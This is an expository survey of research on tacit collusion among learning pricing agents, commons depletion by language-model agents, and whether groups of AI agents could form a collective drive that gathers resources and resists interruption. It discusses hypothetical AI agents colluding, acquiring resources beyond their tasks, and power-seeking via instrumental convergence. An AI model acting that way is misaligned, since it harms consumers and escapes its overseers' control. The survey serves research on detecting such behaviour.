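# Evidence of collusion and collective resource acquisition among learning AI agents

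## What collusion, resource acquisition and a collective drive are

Two sellers of the same product can keep its price high by reacting to each other, without ever speaking or making an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. They have studied it for decades in markets with few firms, and more recently in markets where firms use learning software to set prices. Researchers now ask similar questions about other AI agents that share a market, a resource or a way of sending messages. They ask whether agents that each pursue their own reward or task can come to act as if they were colluding, and whether a group of agents can come to seek something that nobody asked its members to seek.

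*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of how collusion might arise between two online booksellers. One manager, unhappy with thin margins, installs a program that experiments with pricing rules and looks for the most profitable one. The other manager has recently done the same. Neither knows about the other's program or understands their own. Profits dip slightly at first, then rise along with prices, and both managers keep the software. The paper leaves open how easily programs could do this in a real market.

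### Sellers who hold a price up

The usual benchmark for judging whether a price is high is the Nash price, at which no seller could earn more in the current period by changing only its own price. The upper benchmark is the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would charge. Any price above the Nash price is called supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use a simulated market that many pricing experiments share. Each of two sellers pays 1 to supply a unit, the Nash price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Customers drift towards the cheaper seller, though not all of them switch. Their demand formula implies these profits per period:

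| Prices | Seller A earns | Seller B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Both sellers prefer the middle row to the top one. But from the middle row, each can do even better for one period by cutting its price while the other keeps its price unchanged. If both cut, prices fall back towards the Nash price.

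Enforcement, a response by rivals that makes cheating unprofitable, can stop the slide. In the simplest version, each seller charges the high price until any seller deviates from it, then returns to the Nash price permanently. Under this rule, seller A gains about 0.07 in the period when it cheats and loses about 0.11 in every later period. Whether cheating is profitable overall depends on A's discount factor, the weight it gives next period's profit relative to this period's. In this market, the high price holds if the discount factor is at least about 0.39.

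The calculation is starker when the products are identical, a case that *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) works through. Two colluding sellers split a joint profit, and one that undercuts takes all of it once and nothing afterwards. Half the profit in every period is worth at least as much as all of it once only if the discount factor is at least 1/2. With *n* sellers the threshold becomes 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 0.9 for ten, so collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Ivaldi and colleagues also give two conditions for retaliation to work. It must cost the cheat enough to deter cheating, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out, because a threat that would hurt the firm making it, with no later benefit, is not credible. They acknowledge that the theory does not predict whether a given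 industry will settle on collusion, which leaves much for experiments to find out.

Economists define collusion by how firms react to each other's prices. For Harrington, firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for leaving. A high price is not enough, because it has other possible causes. Firms might, for instance, lobby a government for a price floor and then charge prices above the competitive level without colluding. A seller might also have failed to find its best price. Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 experiments set off much of the work on pricing algorithms, wrote that collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices", which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) quotes as the standard view in economics. The legal test is different. Harrington argues that the booksellers' programs would break no American antitrust law,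 because courts look for an agreement between firms and there was none in this case.

Most studies of AI agents nevertheless measure only the outcome. Tran and Yu (2026) criticize the evidence on language-model agents for this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. The typical result is a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the monopoly or cartel benchmark. Researchers compute it from prices, profits or quantities, and its value depends on which they use. In the market above, a price of 1.775 gives a price index of about 0.67. This shows where the price lies between the two benchmarks, but not how seller B would respond if seller A cut its price, because A never did so in the recorded play.

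Detecting enforcement requires a forced-deviation test, an experiment that makes one agent depart from the group's behavior and measures how the others respond. Tran and Yu calculate that in this kind of market, a seller interested only in this period's profit will still follow a rival's price cut by 0.29 to 0.44 of its size, because that is its best reply. A response suggests enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut loses money for the seller that made it.

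There is a reasonable case for defining collusion by its outcomes. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) presents Harrington's definition alongside one that counts any persistent supracompetitive outcome from learning algorithms that nobody designed to produce it, and adopts the second. The paper reports the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produces them. This seems right for a regulator deciding whether shoppers overpay. The outcome-based definition is less useful for choosing a remedy, since breaking up a punishment scheme requires different measures from correcting a program's errors about its market. It also cannot establish whether the agents are working together, because that depends on how they treat one another.

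### Users who empty a lake

Resource acquisition means gaining possession or control of more of something useful, such as money, computing power, access to systems or fish. It causes particular problems when the resource is shared. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines a common-pool resource as one that is costly to keep people out of and that leaves less for others when someone uses it. Examples include fisheries, groundwater, and built systems such as irrigation networks and the World Wide Web. Users can exhaust many of these resources.

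*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated fishery for language-model agents. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Five fishers take their catch each month, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit of 100. If each fisher takes 10 tons, 50 remain, the stock returns to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely.

If one fisher takes 12 tons instead of 10, the lake ends the month with 48 tons and recovers only to 96. To bring it back to 100, the five must land 46 tons the next month instead of 50. If they share that shortfall equally, each gives up 0.8 tons. The greedy fisher still comes out 1.2 tons ahead, while the other four each lose 0.8 tons and gain nothing. Any of the others would have the same reason to take extra.

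If all five fishers take 12 tons a month, the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 40 in the first month and recovers to 80. After the second month's catch it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the fishers want 60 tons but only 40 are left, so they take them all and the lake is empty. Each has landed 32 tons in total, compared with the 120 each would have landed over a year of restraint.

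This result can be avoided, and it is not a sign of coordination. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users of a commons were caught in this process. Ostrom and colleagues reviewed three decades of later evidence and concluded that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable". People have managed pastures, forests and canals for centuries, most reliably where they can talk, make rules and punish those who break them.

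Overfishing and price-fixing can look alike, since in both cases the agents seem to be grabbing what they can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats a depleted commons as a failure of cooperation that leaves the agents themselves worse off, and collusion as successful cooperation that someone else would rather prevent. In a fishery, the group most like a cartel is the one that keeps the lake full, because its members limit their catch, pass up private gains and turn on anyone who takes too much. An emptied lake is therefore poor evidence that the fishers were acting together.

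### Where the learning is stored

AI agents "learn" in two senses, and the evidence mixes them. An agent's experience can change its later behaviour through the stored numbers that training adjusts, or through the text the agent reads. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) calls these two routes weights and context.

The stored numbers are the weights of a neural network in a language model, and usually a table in older pricing experiments. Most of those experiments use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. If there are 15 possible prices and a situation consists of the two sellers' last prices, each seller's table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 estimates. The agent tries prices, observes its profit and adjusts the estimates. Once training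 stops and the experimenter freezes the table, the agent still reacts to its rival but no longer learns.

A prompted agent is a language model whose weights never change. It adapts only through the past prices, earlier attempts or notes to itself in its prompt, but its behaviour can still change substantially. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave one small model a stream of related software, database and simulated-laboratory tasks. Keeping earlier attempts in the prompt raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% with frozen weights, and training the weights as well added only about two more percentage points. The agent worked alone on these tasks, so the results don't directly show how agents behave in markets.

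The difference matters when someone tries to undo what the agents have learned. Deleting the history removes whatever a prompted agent picked up from it, but doesn't remove a habit stored in the weights, which every copy of the model shares. Copies often interact in this research because many studies use self-play, in which an agent trains or competes against copies of itself.

### From many agents to a group

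In a loosely coupled system, agents affect one another through a market, a shared resource or messages but have no common controller. Booksellers' programs and fishers are both examples. A team of programs that takes orders from one coordinating program is not loosely coupled, and if such a team goes after resources, the coordinator is the place to look for the cause.

People often confuse three different things in a loosely coupled system. Suppose a hundred agents work on unrelated jobs and can all rent machines on one company account. If each has a slow job and rents one more machine, the bill jumps. This is accumulation, in which many agents each take more for reasons unrelated to the others. If the agents instead divide the available machines among themselves and shut out any agent that breaks the arrangement, they are coordinating to take more, though each may still be doing so only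 to finish its own job. In the third case, the agents seek more as a group. They keep collecting machines after the jobs are done, newly added agents take up the practice, and no single agent's instructions account for it.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), drawing on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, suggests that advanced agents could form group agents, such as automated corporations, whose motives differ from those of their members. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish emergent goals from mere accumulation, using termites as an example. It is odd to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts what the colony does. In early 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

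Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define collective agency mathematically. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Their example is a standard reinforcement learning design with two parts. An "actor" picks whatever action the "critic" scores highest, and the critic is trained only to make its scores accurate. Neither part maximises the true reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. They caution that any behaviour fits some goal if the goal is trivial enough. For example, any system can be described as maximising a quantity that never changes, but that description can't be proved wrong because it predicts nothing.

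One could also try to measure whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that people who say this about groups of AI agents should have to test it, by separating what each agent's behaviour predicts alone from what only the combination predicts (synergy). Its leading example is an experiment by Christoph Riedl in which ten language-model agents each propose a whole number, the proposals should add up to a hidden target, and the agents are told only "too high" or "too low". Groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between members. A group can show synergy without pursuing a goal, and Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, warns against reading much into synergy alone, since it also appears in very simple systems.

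The underlying worry is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Hammond and colleagues think that power-seeking and self-preservation could be useful to a collective even where they are useless to its members. If the thesis also holds for groups, individually harmless agents could together form a system that gathers resources and resists interruption.

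### Four tests of a collective drive

"Collective drive" has no settled technical meaning, so a working definition will have to do. A collective drive is a tendency of a group to seek something that persists when members, tasks or incentives change and is more than the sum of what anyone told or rewarded each member to do. "Seek" carries only the behavioural sense that Jørgensen and colleagues give to goals, with no claim about experience or intention. The demand for persistence goes beyond their account, because a goal that vanishes when one agent leaves is hard to credit to the group. Four tests follow from the definition:

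1. The benchmark test: the outcome departs from the competitive or uncoordinated benchmark.
2. The holding test: members act to hold it there.
3. The survival test: it survives a change of members, task or incentive.
4. The surplus test: the group gathers resources beyond what its members' tasks require.

The benchmark test is the easiest to run, at least where there is a Nash price to compute. In the fishery, the uncoordinated benchmark is an empty lake, so a full lake is a departure from it. Even with a benchmark, an index can mislead. Tran and Yu prove that traders who follow a fixed rule and ignore market conditions can score as highly competitive in one market and as a cartel in another, though they behave the same way in both.

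An outcome passes the holding test most clearly when agents enforce it, and the clearest way to look for enforcement is to force an agent to deviate. An outcome that persists only because no agent has tried anything else does not pass.

An experimenter can run the survival test by swapping partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen pricing agents from separate training runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, so whatever had kept prices up was specific to the original pairs. A habit that survives a swap could still belong to each agent separately, because if all the agents are copies of one model with the same habit in its weights, replacing one copy with another changes nothing. Running one agent alone, or among agents of a different kind, can help distinguish such an individual habit from a collective one.

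The surplus test separates a cartel from a collective drive. Suppose the two booksellers' programs charge the monopoly price, punish every price cut and continue to do so after one of them is replaced. They pass three tests, but the money they collect is exactly what each manager asked for, so they have a cartel, not a collective drive. An agent told to earn as much as possible can never earn enough, so nothing its group gathers can count as surplus. The test therefore needs tasks with an end, such as writing a report or fixing a bug, so that an observer can see whether the group keeps collecting after the work no longer requires it.

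## Simulated markets with reinforcement-learning pricing algorithms

Well before 2020, some learning programs in simulated markets ended up charging high prices or holding back output. In a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, agents that competed on quantity produced less than the Nash equilibrium amount. They produced even less when they had no memory of past play, although agents without memory can't punish rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) suspected that such agents had failed to learn their best strategy. Their experiments, which became the starting point for most later work, also recorded how each agent would respond if its rival cut its price.

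### How a pricing agent learns

The market is the one from the previous section, with two sellers, a unit cost of 1, a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues gave each agent 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Each agent knows only the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period, which is called its state. For every state *s* and price *p*, the agent keeps a table entry *Q*(*s*, *p*), which estimates the total profit it will earn from now on if it charges *p* in that state, with later profit counting for less.

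In each period, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It finds the row of its table for the current state.
2. It either picks a price at random or picks the price with the highest estimate in that row.
3. It observes its profit π and the new state *s*′.
4. It revises the one estimate it has just used and leaves the rest alone.

The revision follows this formula:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [π + δ × (highest estimate in the row for *s*′)]

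In the main experiment, the learning rate α, which sets how much weight new experience gets, was 0.15, and the discount factor δ was 0.95.

Suppose the estimate for a price cut is 5.60 and the cut brings in 0.363. If the best estimate in the next state is also 5.60, the formula gives 0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × (0.363 + 0.95 × 5.60), or about 5.61, so cutting looks slightly better than before. But if the rival has tended to follow cuts with low prices, the best estimate in the next state might be only 5.00. The estimate for the cut then drops to about 5.53. Through such updates, the agent can learn that cutting is unprofitable, even though it has no model of its rival and no concept of punishment.

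Random choices let the agent try prices it would not choose based on its current estimates. The probability of a random choice falls as *e*^(−β*t*), where *t* is the number of elapsed periods and β was 0.000004 in the main experiment. An agent therefore always chooses prices at random at first, but does so 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2% after a million. A single Q-learning agent in a stable environment will find its best strategy under fairly mild conditions, but this is not guaranteed for two agents learning together, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

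### What a price cut is worth

Sales follow a standard formula called logit demand. Let *w* = *e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) measure how attractive a price *p* is to customers. Each seller's sales are its own *w* divided by 1 plus the sum of both sellers' *w*, where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

If both sellers charge 1.80, each has a *w* of about 2.23 and sells 2.23/(2.23 + 2.23 + 1), or 0.408 units. With a margin of 0.80, each earns about 0.327 per period. The profit-based collusion index is the average profit minus the Nash profit, divided by the gap between monopoly and Nash profit. Here it is (0.3266 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.90. An index based on prices would be lower, at 0.72, because profit hardly changes as prices approach the monopoly level.

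If one seller cuts its price to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.80, the cutter's *w* rises to 4.95, its sales to 0.606 and its profit to about 0.363, a gain of 0.037 for one period. If both sellers then fall back to the Nash price, the cutter loses 0.104 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth about 1.97 today, more than fifty times the gain. Even a single period at the Nash price would cost it about 0.099 after discounting. A mild, brief punishment is therefore enough to make cutting unprofitable in this market, as long as the rival carries it out.

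### What the agents did

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment. In each session, two agents played each other until neither one's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, the average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and it was 0.85 in the main experiment.

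In 28% of the sessions, both agents settled on the same fixed price, and in 37% each settled on a different fixed price. In the rest, prices repeated in a cycle, usually of two periods.

Two further results count against the possibility that the agents were badly trained and passed the benchmark test of high profit by accident. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which gave the threat of future punishment little weight, the profit index fell to 0.16. Much of the remaining 0.16 could come from the price grid, which does not contain the exact Nash price. The researchers also calculated the best reply to each agent's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both agents were already playing the best reply to each other, and the average agent gave up only 0.2% of its profit by playing something else.

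To test whether the agents' pricing would hold, the researchers forced a deviation. Using the agents' final strategies, they made one agent cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period, then let it return to its own strategy. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next five to seven periods. The rival's response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

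The response was also much larger than the partial one that Tran and Yu calculated for a short-sighted seller. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the most profitable one-period cut was to about 1.61, but the rival responded by dropping to about 1.54, undercutting the agent that had cut first. After small cuts, both agents lowered their prices again in the next period, which is hard to explain as prices drifting back to where they had been.

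The agents never learned to retaliate permanently against price cuts, unlike sellers in the textbook version of collusion. Calvano and colleagues' plausible explanation is that agents that experiment will eventually cut a price by chance, and permanent retaliation would then have trapped both of them at low prices.

The researchers then changed the market in several ways, one at a time:

| Market | Average profit index |
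|---|---|
| Two identical sellers (main experiment) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Demand moves at random, smaller swings | 0.80 |
| Demand moves at random, larger swings | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

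Some of the decline with more sellers comes from poorer learning. With four sellers, the learning algorithm needs a table of more than 750,000 estimates, and the researchers had not lengthened the exploration to match. With three sellers and more exploration, the index rose to about 0.75. In the markets with unequal costs, the less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of the gain. This lowered the total gain because the more efficient seller did not expand as much as it would in a cartel.

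Entry and exit weakened enforcement the most. Both agents played their best reply in fewer than 10% of those sessions, punishments were mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Profits were still above the competitive level, so this market passed the benchmark test, but its results on the holding test were much weaker.

### Sellers that move in turn

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) simulates two pricing agents that take turns setting prices, since in practice two pricing programs will rarely change their prices at the same moment. The products are identical, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and production costs nothing. Each agent sees only its rival's current price and chooses from seven prices between 0 and 1. The monopoly price is 0.5, which earns each seller 0.125 per period when both charge it.

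After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in what Klein defines as a collusive equilibrium, where profits are above the competitive benchmark and neither agent can do better against the other's strategy. In 241 of those, the agents had settled on the monopoly price. When Klein forced one agent to cut its price in these 241 runs, the cut set off a downward price spiral in which that agent lost more profit than it had gained, and prices then returned to the monopoly level. This is good evidence that the agents enforced collusion in those runs, but Klein did not test the other 759 runs this way.

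With 25 prices to choose from, the agents almost never reached an equilibrium. Instead, their prices followed an Edgeworth cycle, in which sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. Retail petrol prices often move this way. The same agent made the costly jump every time and the other profited from it, so average prices stayed high even though the agents were not both playing their best reply.

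*Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* adds randomly changing production costs to Klein's market. Profits still stayed above the competitive level, but as uncertainty grew, the fixed prices and regular cycles disappeared and only price wars remained.

### A century of training

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their agents learn very slowly. At one of their middle settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel make the most detailed criticism in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), where they assess this delay against the agents' own goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total it is trying to maximise. During those 165 periods, an exploring agent sets almost all its prices at random. Any collusive profits therefore arrive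 hundreds of thousands of periods too late to matter to a firm that discounts at that rate.

Random pricing also does well in this market, because most of the 15 prices lie above the Nash price. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two agents choosing at random earn about 0.280 each, a profit index of about 0.50. Any index measured during training is therefore suspect. The 0.85 measured after training is less doubtful, since short-sighted agents with the same price grid fell to 0.16.

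To see why learning takes so long, den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, Nash and monopoly. An agent cannot influence a rival that prices mostly at random, so it gains nothing by learning to reward and punish that rival. Such strategies become stable only once random exploration has fallen far enough. Both agents must then happen to choose the monopoly price at the same time, several times in quick succession, before their estimates favour it. Making exploration decline ten times faster cut the share of sessions that ended in a collusive equilibrium from 46% to 16%, and making it decline a hundred times faster cut the share to 1%.

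They also use the two-price market to show that a forced deviation can appear to be punished even when the arrangement isn't stable. They construct a pair of strategies in which a price cut by seller 1 leads to one period of low prices and then a return to high ones. But if seller 2 cuts its price, seller 1 does nothing, so seller 2 could undercut forever. The logic is sound, which means a forced-deviation test should cover both sellers. The example is less convincing as an account of the original experiments, because seller 2 passes up about 9% of its profit by not undercutting, whereas the agents in the main experiment gave up an average of 0.2%.

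Calvano and colleagues gave three answers to the concern that the algorithms learn too slowly: prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, firms could train their agents offline before using them, and better algorithms would learn faster. Den Boer and colleagues dispute the second, arguing that a firm can't discover what its customers will pay without selling to them.

Some evidence now supports the third. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic, a more modern method, in the same market. The method replaces the table with neural networks, so that one observation also informs the estimates for nearby prices, and it explores more where it is less certain. Training took 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices.

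The faster agents colluded less, with an average profit index of about 0.30, lower than random pricing would earn. When Frick forced agents to undercut, the cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. Those losses may not all reflect punishment, because the share was about 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level and there was little collusion to enforce. Frick's results do show that a minority of pairs can learn to punish on a much shorter timescale, but six years is still a long time to lose money on experiments.

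Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that AI developers often use to train language models. It reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or roughly seven months of hourly prices, but it charged high prices whatever the rival did, so no threat of punishment sustained them. By contrast, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that PPO moved towards the Nash price in the markets it studied. Calvano and colleagues later distinguished "genuine" collusion, in which reward and punishment sustain high prices, from "spurious" collusion, in which agents merely fail to find a profitable price cut, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts.

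### Why would both firms choose the same program?

In most of these experiments, both agents run the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time. Den Boer and colleagues argue that a firm would have good reason to choose a different algorithm, such as Exp3, a simple published method that shifts towards prices that have earned high profits and ignores what the rival charged. They scored each pairing with an index based on discounted profit from the first period onwards, which takes into account profit lost while learning. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning agents each scored 0.49. A firm that switched to Exp3 raised its own score to 0.62 and reduced its Q-learning rival's to 0.26. If both switched, each scored 0.37.

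Firms therefore face the same dilemma in choosing an algorithm as in choosing a price. Both do better with two Q-learning agents than with two copies of Exp3, but each has an incentive to switch to Exp3. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the early literature, describes a similar result for a neural-network version of Q-learning. This version learned to collude with a copy of itself faster than ordinary Q-learning did, but it exploited an ordinary Q-learning agent when paired with one.

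*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the settings of pricing algorithms as moves in a game. Each of two designers chose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning agent, and the researchers simulated all one million combinations. When each designer chose the best reply to the other's settings, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. All the highly collusive combinations gave the two agents different settings, so high collusion did not require identical agents. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that someone has to coordinate the settings for the agents to collude, and they would treat this as explicit collusion by the designers. The agents never stopped exploring and their profits counted from the first round, which makes collusion harder than in the original experiments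 but is closer to what a firm would face.

The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* likewise argues that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. But competing shops could also run the same program without having agreed on anything, because they may rent their pricing software from the same company. That company would know that they shared it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling such software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

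### Opponents an agent has not met

Calvano and colleagues ran an early form of the survival test. They paired trained agents with agents trained in other sessions and let them continue learning without random exploration. The profit index immediately dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. They took this as a sign that offline training might help firms after all. Den Boer and colleagues object that even this shorter recovery takes far longer than the 165 periods that matter to the firm.

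Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that earlier studies made a basic machine-learning mistake by evaluating agents in the same environment they were trained in. To test this, they trained pairs of agents separately, froze their strategies and then matched agents from different pairs. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices fell to the Nash level. Each agent had evidently learned to deal with its own training partner, including which prices that partner responded to as normal, but had not learned to collude in general.

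Eschenbaum and colleagues found a way to make high prices survive a change of partner in some markets. They let each agent see only its own last price, which forced it to learn simpler patterns. But an agent that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so the threat of punishment can't be what keeps prices high in this version. They think the real danger may be that competitors settle on a common approach to design before their programs interact.

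Familiar partners also seem to matter during learning. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that agents learn higher prices when they keep the same partner than when they rotate among several. The operator of an online marketplace decides whether partners rotate, so rotating them may be a way to discourage collusion. When the researchers paired trained agents with unfamiliar partners, however, they couldn't tell how much of the effect came from adaptation to one partner and how much from the disruption any new partner would cause.

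### The field in 2025 and 2026

Q-learning remains the standard example in this literature, mainly because it is simple and lets researchers compare results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that it is important or widespread in commercial pricing. Klein did not expect any firm to rely on it alone and offered his results as a proof of concept. Recent studies have moved towards more realistic conditions. For example, *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) studies agents that can observe changes in demand, and *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses neural-network methods.

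Calvano and colleagues' original finding still holds in the market they studied. Two programs can learn, without being told to collude, to keep prices high and to answer a price cut with a costly cut of their own. There is less support for the claim that pricing algorithms will generally do this. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tested many standard learning methods in markets where the cheapest seller takes every customer, and most of them converged to the Nash price.

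## How learning algorithms can reach high prices without punishing rivals

A pricing agent that has no record of its rival's last price cannot punish a price cut. Pairs of such agents still sometimes settle on prices well above the Nash price. This happens because each agent judges a price by the profit it has earned at that price, and those profits can be a poor guide if, for example, the agent stops experimenting too early or its rival was experimenting at the same time.

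### A market with two prices

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe a market small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers with no costs each charge either 0.50 or 2. Customers buy 2.5 units if the lower price is 0.50 and 1 unit if it is 2. They buy only from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Prices | Seller A earns | Seller B earns |
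|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both charge 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| A charges 0.50, B charges 2 | 1.25 | 0 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so 0.50 is the Nash price.

Suppose both sellers use a simple Q-learning agent that ignores past prices and future profits. Each agent keeps a profit estimate for each price and always charges the price with the higher estimate. It then moves that estimate halfway towards the profit it just earned. Both agents start with the same optimistic estimates, 1.50 for the low price and 1.40 for the high one.

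| Period | Estimate for 0.50 | Estimate for 2 | Both charge | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 2 | 1 |

From period 6 onwards, both agents charge 2. The estimate for the high price settles at 1, and the estimate for the low price stays at 0.84 because neither agent charges it again. An agent would earn 1.25 by undercutting, but neither has seen that profit because whenever one charged 0.50, the other did too.

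The high price would end if A charged 0.50 by chance just once while B charged 2. A would earn 1.25 and B nothing. Under the same updating rule, both agents would then charge 0.50 permanently, starting three periods later. The high price therefore passes the benchmark test but fails the holding test.

### The theorem on lock-in

In *Learning to Charge More*, first posted in 2025, Chica, Guo and Lerman prove that Q-learning agents can lock in a high price in a much wider class of markets. The theorem covers any number of firms and any finite list of prices. It assumes that demand and costs stay fixed, profits are never negative, and each firm sees the previous period's prices. It also requires a Nash price and another price, *p*ᶜ, that earns every firm more than the Nash price if they all charge it. The learning rate must lie strictly between 0 and 1 and must not shrink so fast that learning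 effectively stops.

The firms experiment until a deadline *T*. Until then, each chooses a price with probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/β), where *Q* is its current estimate for that price and a larger β makes the choice more random. After the deadline, it always chooses the price with the highest estimate. All firms charge *p*ᶜ forever if two conditions hold at the deadline:

1. Each firm's estimate for *p*ᶜ is higher than its estimate for any other price, both in the state the market is in at the deadline and in the state where everyone has just charged *p*ᶜ.
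2. In the second of those states, no firm's estimate for another price exceeds π/(1 − δ), the value of earning the profit π from *p*ᶜ forever with discount factor δ.

The second condition matters because the estimate for *p*ᶜ moves towards π/(1 − δ) as the firms keep charging that price. If another price had an estimate above that value, a firm would eventually switch to it. Neither condition requires undercutting to actually be unprofitable.

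Chica and colleagues then ask whether learning can produce these conditions from a table in which every estimate is zero. They prove that the probability of lock-in at *p*ᶜ is at least

∏ₜ ∏ᵢ 1 / (1 + *m* × *e*^(−*y*ᵢₜ/βₜ)),

with the product taken over every firm *i* and every period *t* before the deadline. Here *m* is the number of other prices, and *y*ᵢₜ is a minimum for firm *i*'s estimate of *p*ᶜ if everyone has charged it so far. It is zero in the first two periods.

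In the two-price market with two periods of experimentation, the bound is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, the chance that both firms pick the high price in both periods. With two firms and 15 prices, it can't exceed 1 in 50,625. The bound is small because the proof counts only the path on which every firm happens to choose *p*ᶜ in every experimental period. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how often it happens. The same argument works for the Nash price whenever that price earns a profit, so chance in the experimental phase can determine which price the firms end up with.

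A companion result covers tables that start with random estimates, but it requires the learning rates used during experimentation to add up to less than 1/4. The learning rate of 0.15 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment would exceed that limit after two periods. The theorem also doesn't cover price cycles such as Klein's, and it doesn't establish whether ignorance or punishment explains existing simulations. After long experimentation, an agent's estimate for a price cut may be low because it has tried cutting and its rival responded with low prices.

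### Learning that falls into step

In the worked example, one experiment ended the high price because each new profit counted for half of the estimate. With the much smaller learning rates that researchers normally use, high prices can survive even when the agents never stop experimenting. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute this to what they call "spontaneous coupling".

They explain it with a game in which two players have 2 dollars each and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of *g*, which is between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each gets 3.60 when both invest and 2 when both keep their money. When only one invests, the investor gets 1.80 and the other player 3.80. Each player always earns more by keeping the money, just as each seller does by undercutting in the pricing example.

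The Q-learning agents in this game have no memory of past moves, so they can't retaliate. In simulations with 10% exploration, they still go through a recurring cycle:

1. Both agents invest. Occasional experiments show that keeping the money pays 3.80, and the estimate for keeping it slowly rises.
2. One agent switches to keeping its money. The other now earns only 1.80 from investing, so it soon switches too.
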